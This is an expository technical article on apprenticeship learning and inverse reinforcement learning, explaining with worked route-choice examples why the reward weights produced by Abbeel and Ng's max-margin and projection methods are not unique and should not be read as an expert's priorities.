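# Why the reward weights found by matching an expert's feature expectations are not unique

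## What does matching an expert's feature expectations guarantee?

Apprenticeship learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by watching a demonstrator, without being told what counts as doing the task well. Researchers call the demonstrator the expert, though it can be a person or another program and need not be especially good at the task. The learner has to find a way of acting that does about as well as the expert by the expert's own hidden standard. Inverse reinforcement learning is the related task of inferring that standard from the expert's behaviour, in the form of a reward function that gives each situation a numerical score.

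Imitating an expert and inferring the expert's reward function have been overlapping tasks since *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) proposed using the second to do the first. Its algorithms guess a reward function, compute the best behaviour for it, compare that behaviour with the expert's, and guess again. They produce a way of acting that carries a proven guarantee, along with a list of weights, one for each thing the expert might care about. Abbeel and Ng did not claim that the weights show the expert's priorities, such as how much safety matters relative to speed, although they resemble a list of priorities. They conceded in their abstract that "we may never recover the expert's reward function". Whether the weights can still be read as priorities depends first on what the guarantee covers.

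### Policies, features and weights

The setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions. At each step the world is in some state, the decision-maker picks an action, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. In highway driving, for instance, the state might record the car's lane and the distance to the nearest other car, and the actions would be ways of steering. A policy π gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, in each state. A reward function R assigns a number to each state. A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ, so later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is its expected total discounted reward.

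The learner can see all of this except R. Abbeel and Ng make the problem manageable by assuming that R is linear in known features. A feature is a measured property of a state, such as being in the right lane, on a scale from 0 to 1. With k features, φ₁ to φₖ, the reward is

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s),

and the numbers w₁ to wₖ are the reward weights. The expert has some true weights w\*, which the learner does not know. A negative weight marks something the expert wants to avoid, such as a collision.

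Linearity has a convenient consequence. Write the value of a policy as an average over the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on that it passes through, put in the linear reward, and then pull w out of the average, which is allowed because w is the same at every step:

value of π = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ)] = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π).

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature when the learner follows π. With γ = 0.9, a driver who never leaves the right lane collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 units of the right-lane feature, while one who is there every other step, starting with the first, collects about 5.3. No feature total can exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 10 here.

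The value of a policy depends on its feature expectations μ(π), which an observer can estimate by watching the behaviour for long enough, and on the weights w, which represent the expert's preferences and cannot be observed. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value whatever the weights are. A policy that matches the expert's feature expectations is therefore guaranteed to match the expert's value, but the match does not determine the expert's weights.

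In a small example, a commuter can take any of five routes, each with a score for time saved and a score for comfort. The trip is a single decision, so there is no discounting, and a route's feature expectations are its two scores. The commuter is the expert and takes route B, which scores 0.7 on both features, so the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, are (0.7, 0.7).

| Route | Time saved | Comfort | Value if w = (0.6, 0.4) | Value if w = (0.4, 0.6) | Value if w = (0, 0) |
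|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| D | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |

### Why a ratio of weights looks like a trade-off

If the commuter's true weights are (0.6, 0.4), the commuter would give up as much as 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 units of comfort to save one unit of time. This trade-off is what people usually want to learn from the weights. The absolute size of the weights means little by itself, since doubling both changes none of the commuter's choices. The survey *Inverse Optimization* (2021) observes that a normalisation constraint often resolves this ambiguity of scale in the related field of inverse optimisation. Such a constraint does not determine the ratio between the weights.

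Rawat and Rust's *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2024 project in which Barnes and colleagues fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. Rawat and Rust write that the data revealed preferences that reflect trade-offs between traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and that the resulting recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24 percent. The improvement doesn't show that these are the drivers' actual trade-offs, because it would be just as large if a quite different set of trade-offs had led to the same recommendations.

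The table shows how easily that can happen. Under (0.6, 0.4), the commuter values a unit of time more than a unit of comfort, and under (0.4, 0.6), only two thirds as much. B is the best route in both cases. Under (0, 0), the commuter cares about neither, so every route ties and B is again among the best.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, made this point about inverse reinforcement learning in general four years before Abbeel and Ng. They characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and called the size of that set "degeneracy", a key issue in every version of the problem they studied. The set always includes the all-zero reward. They used heuristics to choose a reward from the set, mainly preferring rewards that separate the observed policy as much as possible from the alternatives. The Gradient's *Learning from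 humans* describes another heuristic, a penalty that favours rewards that are non-zero in only a few states. These heuristics are sensible, but the analyst supplies the preference for a large separation or a sparse reward, and the expert would have behaved the same way without it.

Excluding the all-zero reward requires an assumption about the expert, because behaviour alone cannot rule it out. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that an agent with an all-zero reward may behave in any way, including exactly as an agent with some other reward would. An algorithm that always identified the first agent correctly would therefore have to misjudge the second, and vice versa. It is usually reasonable to assume that the expert's reward is not all zero.

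Nor is zero the only route to ambiguity. Give every state s an arbitrary number h(s), and add γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Along any path the additions cancel in sequence, and all that remains is −h(s₀), which depends on the starting state and on nothing the agent does. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Since h was arbitrary, there are infinitely many such rewards. (Not all of them are linear in a given set of features, so the assumption of linearity does rule some out.)

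Changing the model of how the expert chooses does not make the reward unique either. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) considers three common models, one in which the expert acts optimally and two in which the expert acts with some randomness, and finds that a whole set of rewards fits the expert's policy in each. Rawat and Rust give an example for experts who choose at random but favour better actions. If the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the expert picks it, the reward reproduces the behaviour perfectly but contains no information beyond the behaviour itself.

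### The bound, step by step

Abbeel and Ng's way round all this was to stop asking for the reward. Suppose the learner has somehow found a policy π̃ whose feature expectations lie within a small distance ε of the expert's:

‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε.

The symbol ‖·‖₂ means the ordinary length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. How much better or worse than the expert can this policy do under the expert's true weights?

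1. By the formula value = w·μ, the difference in value is |w\*·μ(π̃) − w\*·μ_E|.
2. Both terms contain w\*, so this equals |w\*·(μ(π̃) − μ_E)|. Only the gap between the two vectors of feature expectations matters.
3. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that the dot product of two vectors is never larger in size than the product of their lengths. (The dot product equals that product times the cosine of the angle between the vectors, and a cosine stays between −1 and 1.) So the difference is at most ‖w\*‖₂ ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖₂.
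4. If the expert's weight vector has length at most 1, the difference is at most 1 × ε = ε.

The proof uses only a limit on the length of the expert's weight vector. It doesn't use the vector's direction, which determines how the expert trades features off against each other.

In the route example, suppose the learner takes B nine times out of ten and A the rest of the time. Its feature expectations are (0.73, 0.63), which differ from the expert's by (0.03, −0.07), a vector of length about 0.076. If the commuter cares only about comfort, the learner's expected reward is 0.07 lower than the expert's. If the commuter cares only about time, it is 0.03 higher, and with equal weights of 0.5 it is 0.02 lower. No weight vector of length 1 or less can make the two expected rewards differ by more than about 0.076.

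### Norm balls and the worst weights

The limit on the length of the weight vector depends on how length is measured. A norm ball is the set of all weight vectors whose length, by a given measure, is at most a fixed bound. The 2-norm ball uses ordinary length, and the 1-norm ball uses the sum of the absolute values of the weights. With two features and a bound of 1, the 2-norm ball is a disc of radius 1, and the 1-norm ball is a diamond inside it with corners at 1 and −1 on each axis. The vector (0.7, 0.7) is in the disc because its ordinary length is about 0.99, but it is outside the diamond because its absolute values add up to 1.4.

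Abbeel and Ng assume that the true weights lie in the 1-norm ball, to keep the reward of any state between −1 and 1 when features run from 0 to 1. Step 4 of the proof then follows because a vector's length (its 2-norm) never exceeds the sum of its entries' absolute values (its 1-norm). Their algorithms nevertheless search over the larger 2-norm ball. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a forthcoming textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), states the assumption with the 2-norm and gives the same reason, that rewards should not exceed 1. But the 2-norm assumption does not ensure this. For example, with two features both equal to 1 and weights of (0.7, 0.7), the reward is 1.4. The bound still holds, since it needs only the 2-norm, but the two versions guarantee slightly different things, so it is worth checking which norm a given source uses.

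Either way, the guarantee depends on the bound on the weights, because an expert whose weight vector was ten times longer could lose ten times as much from the same gap in feature expectations.

Over the 2-norm ball, the learner's loss relative to the expert is largest when the weight vector has length 1 and points from the learner's feature expectations to the expert's, because Cauchy-Schwarz becomes an equality exactly when the two vectors lie along the same line. Suppose the learner always takes A. The gap from A to the expert's B is (0.7 − 1, 0.7 − 0) = (−0.3, 0.7), which has a length of about 0.76, so the worst weights are about (−0.39, 0.92). Under these weights, A is worth about −0.39 and B about 0.37, so the loss is about 0.76, the maximum the bound allows. Over the 1-norm ball, the worst weights put all the weight on the single feature with the largest gap, here comfort, and the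 loss is 0.7.

Both of Abbeel and Ng's algorithms choose their weights by looking for the kind of worst case that produces the vector (−0.39, 0.92). This vector makes no sense as a description of the commuter's preferences, because it would mean that the commuter dislikes saving time. It also doesn't explain the commuter's choice, since C is worth 0.92 under these weights and easily beats B. The vector gives the direction in which a learner who takes A falls short, and a learner who takes some other route would fall short in a different direction.

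### A bad expert gets a faithful copy

The derivation bounds the absolute difference in value, so a learner that closely matches the expert's feature expectations cannot do much worse or much better than the expert. Abbeel and Ng assume only that the expert is trying to maximise some linear reward, "without necessarily succeeding", and the proof does not use even that assumption.

A commuter who gives time and comfort equal weights of 0.5 might still take route D out of habit, even though D is worth 0.25 to them and B is worth 0.7. A learner that matches D perfectly has ε = 0 and satisfies the guarantee, but like the commuter, it gets 0.45 less on every trip than it would on B. Abbeel and Ng state only the lower limit in their theorem, that the learner earns at least the expert's value minus ε, but their proof also shows that it earns at most ε more than the expert.

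A saves more time than D and is no less comfortable, but the learner can't tell that A is better without knowing that saving time is good. The norm ball contains weights of both signs, including (−1, 0), under which moving from D to A is a loss. The learner can guarantee an improvement if the analyst assumes that no weight is negative and that the weights add up to 1. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) states the problem for a general set of allowed weights and includes this set, which Syed and Schapire used in 2008, as an example. A learner that tosses a coin between A and B has feature expectations of (0.85, 0.35). That is 0.35 more than D on each feature, so the learner gains exactly 0.35 over the habitual commuter for any weights in the set. The improvement comes entirely from the added assumption about signs and requires no knowledge of which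 feature matters more.

### How many demonstrations are enough?

So far μ_E has been a known quantity. In practice the learner estimates it by averaging the discounted feature totals over m observed trajectories, each one a run of the expert through the task. Abbeel and Ng prove that

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ)

trajectories are enough for the learner to come within ε of the expert's value with probability at least 1 − δ. The logarithm is the natural one.

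The argument splits the permitted error ε into two halves, one for the algorithm and one for the estimate. The algorithm runs until its policy's feature expectations are within ε/2 of the estimated ones. For the estimate, each feature total, multiplied by 1−γ, lies between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, therefore limits the chance that the average of this scaled total over m trajectories is off by more than τ to 2·exp(−2τ²m). The chance that this happens for at least one of the k features is at most 2k·exp(−2τ²m). If every unscaled feature estimate is within ε/(2√k) of the truth, the whole vector is within ε/2. Setting τ = (1−γ)ε/(2√k), requiring the total chance of failure to be at most δ, and solving for m gives the formula.

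With 15 features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the first factor is 30/0.01 = 3,000 and the logarithm of 600 is about 6.4, so about 19,200 trajectories are needed. An error of 1 is not especially strict here, since rewards of at most 1 can add up to a value of 10. Halving the error to 0.5 quadruples the number of trajectories, while cutting the chance of failure from 5 percent to half a percent raises it only to about 26,100. Each trajectory also has to run long enough for the discounted remainder to be negligible. With γ = 0.9, stopping after 44 steps changes no feature total by more than 0.1.

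The formula gives a number of expert trajectories that suffices in the worst case, but far fewer have been enough in practice. Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment had 15 features, and they estimated the expert's feature expectations from one trajectory, two minutes of driving sampled 1,200 times. In their tests on a 128 by 128 grid, with 64 features and γ = 0.99, a few trajectories brought the learner close to the expert's performance. For those tests, the formula with ε = 1 and δ = 0.05 gives about ten million trajectories.

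None of these numbers concerns the weights. More trajectories reduce the error in μ_E, but once that error is zero, further trajectories of the same kind add no information. In the route example, the learner already has the exact value of μ_E, (0.7, 0.7), and still cannot distinguish a commuter who values speed from one who values comfort.

### When the reward is not quite linear

Real experts will care about things the features don't measure. Abbeel and Ng therefore write the true reward as w\*·φ(s) + e(s), where e(s) is the part the features miss. They state that the learner then falls behind the expert by at most an amount proportional to the largest absolute value of e. If that value is c, e can change the value of any policy by at most c/(1−γ), and the difference between two policies by at most 2c/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9 and c = 0.01, the extra loss is at most 0.2.

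This is good for the learner's performance but less good for anyone who wants to interpret the weights. Suppose the commuter does not care about time or comfort and takes B for its sea view, which is worth 0.1 and which neither feature records. A learner that matches (0.7, 0.7) by taking B also gets the sea view, so it loses nothing. The true weights are (0, 0), but weights of (0.5, 0.5) explain the choice perfectly, and an analyst who does not know about the sea view has no reason to doubt them.

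Abbeel and Ng point out that the linear form can express any reward function if every state-action pair has its own feature. But k then equals the number of such pairs, and the number of trajectories in the formula grows slightly faster than k. More features also mean more weights to infer from the same behaviour.

### Two problems with their quantifiers reversed

It helps to put the task that the guarantee concerns next to the task of explaining the expert. Zahavy and colleagues do this in symbols. In the notation used here, and for an expert whose feature expectations some policy can reproduce, the two problems are these:

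- **Apprenticeship learning:** find a policy π such that, for every w in the ball, w·μ(π) ≥ w·μ_E − ε.
- **Inverse reinforcement learning:** find a w in the ball such that, for every policy π, w·μ_E ≥ w·μ(π) − ε.

The goal of apprenticeship learning is to find one policy that is good enough under all weights, while the goal of inverse reinforcement learning is to find one weight vector under which no policy beats the expert by more than ε. An algorithm that achieves the first goal does not necessarily achieve the second, even though the formulas look similar.

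In the commuter example with ε = 0, taking B solves the apprenticeship problem because w·μ(B) equals w·μ_E for every w. Since B does as well as the expert under every weight vector, the match gives no evidence for one weight vector over another. The inverse problem has many solutions, including (0.6, 0.4), (0.4, 0.6) and (0, 0). An algorithm that returns one of these has solved the problem as stated, but it may still have the commuter's priorities backwards.

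Allowing a small tolerance ε lets even more weight vectors pass the test, because any vector passes if it is short enough, whatever its direction. With ε = 0.05, for example, the weights (0.1, 0) pass even though they give comfort no value. Under them A is worth 0.1 and the expert's route, B, is worth 0.07, a difference of only 0.03. Scaled up to (1, 0), the same weights would make A better than B by 0.3, which exceeds the tolerance.

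Von Neumann's minimax theorem connects the two problems, which may be part of why people confuse them. Zahavy and colleagues treat apprenticeship learning as a game in which one player picks a policy to maximise the learner's advantage over the expert and an opponent picks weights to minimise it. By the theorem, the game has the same value whichever player commits first. That value is zero when the expert's feature expectations can be matched and the weights are restricted to the 2-norm ball. The theorem equates the values of the two problems, but it does not make the solution of either one unique. Every weight vector under which the expert is optimal, including the zero vector, is an equally good choice for the opponent. Zahavy and colleagues state that inverse reinforcement learning "does not have a unique solution", and they credit Ng and Russell with the observation.

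A learner can match an expert's feature expectations exactly without finding weights that explain the expert's behaviour. Suppose an erratic commuter tosses a coin each morning to choose between A and E, for average scores of (0.5, 0.25). A learner can match these scores by tossing its own coin. But (0.5, 0.25) lies strictly inside the area that the five routes and their mixtures can reach, so for any nonzero weights, some other route or mixture earns a higher reward. Only the weights (0, 0) make the commuter's behaviour optimal, and they explain nothing because they make every route equally good. Gammelli and colleagues warn more generally that, with an imperfect expert, the optimisation in Abbeel and Ng's method may return all-zero weights and a margin of zero.

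The non-uniqueness of the weights matters more when the environment changes, because one of the main reasons for wanting the weights is to predict what the expert would do in new circumstances. If route B closes for roadworks, a commuter with weights (0.6, 0.4) moves to A, while one with weights (0.4, 0.6) moves to C. A learner that matched B has no basis for choosing between A and C. The guarantee compares policies only in the process where the demonstrations took place, and does not extend to one in which the expert's old behaviour is no longer available. Rawat and Rust make the corresponding point that rewards differing by an arbitrary h give the same best policy under the transition probabilities that produced the data, but can give different ones once those probabilities change.

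### How the result is taught now

Gammelli and colleagues' textbook grew out of a Stanford robotics course that has run every year since 2017, so it is a fair guide to what engineers now learn about the subject. Most of the account is careful. They derive value as weights times feature expectations, write down the inequality that an optimal expert must satisfy, and note under the heading of "reward ambiguity" that w = 0 satisfies it too. They then derive the bound in much the same steps as in 2004 and conclude that matching feature expectations "suffices" without recovering the true weights. Their version differs slightly from the original in that they assume the expert is optimal and require the policy to match from every starting state, whereas Abbeel and Ng average over starting states.

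The textbook's later pseudocode, however, returns a policy together with a weight vector, whereas Abbeel and Ng's own listing returns a set of policies. The textbook describes the vector as "learned parameters" and writes it as ŵ\*, the usual notation for an estimate of the true weights w\*. The chapter's summary adds that inverse reinforcement learning captures the expert's "intent". The proof neither needs nor estimates w\*, but a student who skips it and goes straight to the code will come away with a vector presented as the expert's weights.

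## How do the max-margin and projection methods arrive at their weights?

Both of Abbeel and Ng's algorithms collect policies one at a time until some mixture of them has nearly the expert's feature expectations. To follow a mixture policy, an agent picks one of several policies at random at the start and uses it throughout. Each round uses a new weight vector, so a run produces a series of them, and anyone who wants a single weight vector has to choose one.

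### The max-margin method

Abbeel and Ng's listing has six steps.

1. Pick a policy at random and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weight vector w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. In symbols, w maximises the smallest of the numbers w·(μ_E − μ⁽ʲ⁾), where j runs over the earlier policies. Call that smallest number t.
3. If t ≤ ε, stop.
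4. Treat w as the reward weights and find the policy that earns the most under them. (This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, since the reward is now known.)
5. Compute the new policy's feature expectations.
6. Go back to step 2.

The learner guesses the expert's reward in step 2, and the guess only has to score the expert higher than the policies already tried. Some untried policy may do better than the expert under the same weights, and the learner searches for one in step 4.

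Suppose the learner in the route example starts with D. The expert's route, B, exceeds D by (0.2, 0.7). The unit vector w that gives the largest margin points in the same direction, so it is about (0.27, 0.96). Under these weights B is worth 0.87 and C is worth 0.96, so the learner adds C. The weights that give the expert the largest margin over both D and C are about (0.89, 0.45), and that margin is 0.49. B earns the most under these weights, so the learner adds B. In the next round, no weights can make the expert's route worth more than B, because they are the same route, so the margin t is 0 and the algorithm stops.

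Step 2 is the same calculation that a support vector machine performs to separate two groups of points with a flat boundary, placed to leave the widest possible gap. Here one group contains only μ_E and the other contains the feature expectations of all the policies tried so far. The vector w is the unit vector at right angles to the boundary. With D and C in the second group, the boundary runs parallel to the line from D to C, halfway between that line and B. Only the points closest to the boundary affect its position, so most of the earlier policies usually don't affect w.

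The margin t is also the distance from μ_E to the nearest mixture of the earlier policies. The vector w points from that mixture to μ_E, so it weights each feature in proportion to how far the mixture falls short of the expert on it. The nearest mixture of D and C scores (0.26, 0.48), which is 0.44 below the expert on time and 0.22 below on comfort. Scaling this shortfall to length 1 gives w = (0.89, 0.45).

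When the algorithm stops, it returns the policies and no weights. The stopping rule ensures that for every weight vector in the ball, at least one of the returned policies does nearly as well as the expert. Which policy that is depends on the expert's true weights, which the learner doesn't know. Abbeel and Ng therefore suggest that a person examine the policies and pick an acceptable one. With k features, the person needs to examine no more than k + 1 policies. The alternative is to mix the policies to match μ_E.

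### The projection method

Abbeel and Ng's second algorithm replaces the optimisation in step 2 with simple arithmetic. It keeps track of a single point μ̄, the feature expectations of the current mixture, and each round goes like this:

- Set w = μ_E − μ̄. This difference is the residual. If its length is at most ε, stop.
- Find the policy that earns the most under w, and call its feature expectations μ.
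- Compute α = (μ − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ − μ̄‖₂².
- Move μ̄ to μ̄ + α(μ − μ̄), the point closest to μ_E on the line through μ̄ and μ.

The residual plays the same role as the max-margin vector, but it shrinks as the match improves, while the max-margin vector has length 1 as long as the margin is positive. The two vectors point in the same direction while the learner has only one or two policies. After that their directions can differ, because the max-margin method finds the best mixture of all the policies so far, while the projection method only moves along one line. In Abbeel and Ng's grid tests, averaged over 40 runs, the two methods approached the expert at similar speeds, with the projection method slightly ahead.

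Starting from D, the first residual is (0.7, 0.7) − (0.5, 0) = (0.2, 0.7). Under it, C is worth 0.7 and B is worth 0.63, so the learner adds C. The step from D to C is (−0.5, 1), which gives α = 0.6/1.25 = 0.48 and moves μ̄ to (0.26, 0.48). The second residual is (0.44, 0.22). Under it, B is worth 0.462 and A, the runner-up, is worth 0.44, so the learner adds B. This time α = 1, so μ̄ moves to B and the third residual is (0, 0).

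Abbeel and Ng's method picks the starting policy at random, so the learner could just as well have started somewhere else.

| Start | First w | Route added | μ̄ after adding it | Second w | Route added | Time : comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | (0.2, 0.7) | C | (0.26, 0.48) | (0.44, 0.22) | B | 2 : 1 |
| E | (0.7, 0.2) | A | (0.48, 0.26) | (0.22, 0.44) | B | 1 : 2 |
| A | (−0.3, 0.7) | C | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.2) | B | 1 : 1 |

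All three runs have the same commuter, routes and final policy. Yet an analyst who reads the second w as the commuter's priorities would conclude from the first run that the commuter gives up two units of comfort to save one unit of time, and from the second run that the commuter gives up only half a unit. If the learner starts with B, the residual is zero immediately and there are no weights to report.

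The second residual is always at right angles to the line between the first two routes, here D and C, so the 2 : 1 ratio depends on the positions of two routes the commuter doesn't take. If roadworks ended on D and its time score rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the commuter would still take B and the learner would still end up there, but the ratio would fall to 1.25 : 1.

### Weights as a classifier

In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano takes the resemblance to a support vector machine literally. He describes the method as a contest between two programs, Eva and Arthur. Eva searches for a rule that distinguishes the human expert from every strategy found so far, and Arthur searches for a strategy that Eva's rule would label as human. Eva's rule is the weight vector w. Christiano considers both "reward function" and "classifier" reasonable names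 for it, because he expects the rule to converge towards a reward for successful human-like performance, but he prefers "classifier" because it is less loaded.

The preference seems right, and for a stronger reason than the one he gives. In the route example, the rule doesn't converge towards a reward, because once Arthur takes B, there is nothing left to distinguish and the residual is zero.

Christiano also explains why Eva has to consider all the earlier strategies, not only the latest. Otherwise the two programs could keep repeating the same strategies, as they do in the route example if w is always the difference between the expert and the most recent route. A learner at C gets the weights (0.7, −0.3) and switches to A. At A it gets (−0.3, 0.7) and switches back to C, so it never tries B.

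Christiano's other example is a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star and the learner can't work out how to. Eva may then learn the rule that whoever collects a star is human. A learner rewarded for collecting stars could end up with very few points, even if it could have scored as well as the human. The weight on stars is large because they are hard for the learner to collect, and it would be just as large if the human collected them by accident. Christiano suggests that the human look at the rule, stop collecting stars, and let Eva train again, which an analyst would have no reason to suggest if they took the rule to show the human's priorities.

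*Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024), which builds on Abbeel and Ng's approach, uses the term "witness" for the vector that most clearly separates the learner from the expert. Its method matches features without explicitly computing such a reward, so imitation does not require the weights.

Neural networks can replace the support vector machine, as Christiano suggests in Arbital's *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (2016) works this way. A network called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, and the learner earns reward for pairs that pass as the expert's. A companion paper, *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, explicitly gives up on learning a cost function (a reward with the sign reversed)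 and uses costs that distinguish the expert only as a training signal. According to *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), if the discriminator reaches its optimum in every round, the process settles where the learner's behaviour matches the expert's. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that the best discriminator's log-odds equal the logarithm of the ratio of a transition's likelihood under the expert to its likelihood under the learner, so at a perfect match the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere and the log-odds are zero. Before that point, the reward keeps shifting because the discriminator's boundary moves from round to round, according to *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025). One variant, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, keeps a non-zero score at the match. But with deterministic transitions,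 that score is the logarithm of the probability that the expert picks each action, the same empty reward that Rawat and Rust use to show how little a perfect fit can mean.

### The projection method is the Frank-Wolfe algorithm

Zahavy and colleagues proved that the projection method is a special case of an algorithm that Frank and Wolfe published in 1956 for minimising a convex function over a convex set. The set in this case is the feature-expectation polytope, which contains the feature expectations of every policy and every mixture of policies. In the route example it is the flat shape with corners at the five routes. The function to minimise is half the squared distance to the expert:

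h(x) = ½‖x − μ_E‖₂².

A Frank-Wolfe round has three parts, and each corresponds to a part of the projection method.

1. Compute the direction in which h falls fastest from the current point x. The gradient of h is x − μ_E, so this direction is μ_E − x, which is the residual w.
2. Find the point of the polytope that lies furthest in that direction, meaning the one with the largest w·μ. Since w·μ is the value of a policy under w, this is the same as finding the best policy for those weights.
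3. Move part of the way towards that point. Choosing the step that reduces h the most gives exactly the α in Abbeel and Ng's formula.

The procedure is designed to avoid working with the whole polytope. The polytope's corners come from deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. With |A| actions and |S| states, there are |A|^|S| such policies, so five actions and ten states already give almost ten million. Finding the polytope's closest point directly is impractical, but finding the best policy for one reward is routine. Zahavy and colleagues note the irony that the "projection method" belongs to a family of algorithms known for not needing projections onto the polytope.

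In the Frank-Wolfe reading, w is the direction that most quickly reduces the distance to the expert from the learner's current position. It therefore depends on the path the learner took to get there, which varies with the starting policy and the step sizes. Zahavy and colleagues point out that a fixed schedule, with a step of 2/(t+1) in round t, has the same theoretical guarantee as choosing the best step each time. With that schedule, a learner starting from D alternates between C and A for six rounds, and only the seventh weight vector, about (0.13, 0.27), selects B. Its ratio of time to comfort is about 1 : 2.1, whereas the best-step rule gave 2 : 1 from the same start.

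Each round improves the mixture, not the weight vector. In the run from D, the weights first favour comfort by 3.5 to 1 and then time by 2 to 1, so the second vector does not refine the first. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that both methods "iteratively tune" the weight vector, which makes it sound like an estimate that improves with each round, but they add that matching feature expectations may not yield an accurate reward.

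### How many rounds does it take?

Each round of the projection method multiplies the distance to the expert by the sine of the angle between the residual and the step towards the new policy. In the run from D, the first round reduces the distance from 0.73 to 0.49, a factor of 0.68. The new policy is the best one under w, so it lies at least as far in the direction of w as the expert does. This keeps the angle below 90 degrees and the factor below 1 until the distance reaches ε. From this kind of argument Abbeel and Ng derived, for both of their methods, a bound on the number of rounds of

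O( k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1−γ)ε)) ).

The O means that the formula leaves out constant factors. The standard analysis of Frank-Wolfe removes the logarithm:

O( k/((1−γ)²ε²) ).

The Frank-Wolfe argument uses only the width of the polytope, which is at most √k/(1−γ), and the simple quadratic form of h. With 15 features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, it gives about 6,000 rounds, including constants, while Abbeel and Ng's argument gives about 11,000. With ε = 0.5, the figures are about 24,000 and 52,000. These are worst cases, and Abbeel and Ng stopped after 30 rounds in their driving experiment.

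Zahavy and colleagues then made the algorithm faster. Plain Frank-Wolfe is slow to remove policies that it added early and that are no longer useful, because each round shrinks their share of the mixture only a little. The faster version can also take "away steps", which directly reduce the share of the least useful policy. The number of rounds then grows only with log(1/ε), so each additional digit of accuracy takes about the same number of rounds. That number depends on the shape of the polytope, and Zahavy and colleagues leave expressing this dependence in terms of the decision process itself as an open problem. In their experiments on a 5 by 5 grid and in a driving simulator, averaged over ten runs each, away steps brought the learner closer to the expert than plain Frank-Wolfe did in the same number of rounds.

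All these results are about how many rounds it takes for the residual to become short. They don't limit how much its direction changes along the way, and a faster algorithm takes a different path and produces different weights.

### Which vector would a user report?

Someone who has run one of these algorithms and wants a single weight vector has at least four candidates: the last one computed, the one that generated the policy a person chose by inspection, the one whose policy is closest to the expert, and the average over all rounds. The three runs of the projection method give the following values for these four candidates.

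| Candidate | From D | From E | From A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last vector | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Generated the chosen policy, if the person chooses B | (0.44, 0.22) | (0.22, 0.44) | (0.2, 0.2) |
| Generated the policy closest to μ_E | (0.44, 0.22) | (0.22, 0.44) | (0.2, 0.2) |
| Average of the non-zero vectors | (0.32, 0.46) | (0.46, 0.32) | (−0.05, 0.45) |

**The last vector** is probably the worst choice, though it is the natural one for anyone used to algorithms that converge on an answer. In the projection method, its length is at most ε when the algorithm stops, and at an exact match it is zero and has no direction. In the max-margin method, many vectors solve the optimisation in step 2 equally well when t is 0. In the run from D, one of them is (0.9, 0.1), under which A is worth 0.9 and the expert's route only 0.7. Nothing ruled this vector out because the algorithm never tried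 A.

Sampling error makes the last vector look more informative than it is. Suppose B's scores vary from day to day and the learner estimates μ_E from a few trips as (0.74, 0.72). No route or mixture reaches that point, so the residual cannot go to zero. Zahavy and colleagues note that in such cases the learner has to cap α at 1 to stay inside the polytope. With the cap, the run from D ends at B with a residual of (0.04, 0.02), which looks like the weights of a commuter who values time twice as much as comfort. But this 2 : 1 ratio is just the ratio of the two measurement errors, and an estimate of (0.72, 0.74) would have given a residual of (0.02, 0.04) and a ratio of 1 : 2.

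**The vector that generated the chosen policy** is the one Abbeel and Ng reported for their driving experiment, with the warning that "our theory makes no guarantee about any set of weights w found". The chosen policy is optimal under this vector by construction, but that carries over to the expert's policy only so far as the two behave alike. Someone who inspected the routes from the first run and chose C would report the weights (0.2, 0.7), under which the expert's route is not the best. If they chose the random starting policy, they would have no vector to report, because no vector generated it.

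The candidate weight vector w that generated the closest policy comes with a modest guarantee. If w is scaled to length 1 and that policy's feature expectations are within δ of the expert's, then the expert is within δ of optimal under w. This is because no policy earns more under w than that one, and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the expert earns at most δ less. The user can check δ directly. When δ is 0, as in all three runs, w is one of the feasible weights, meaning the weight vectors under which the expert's observed behaviour is optimal.

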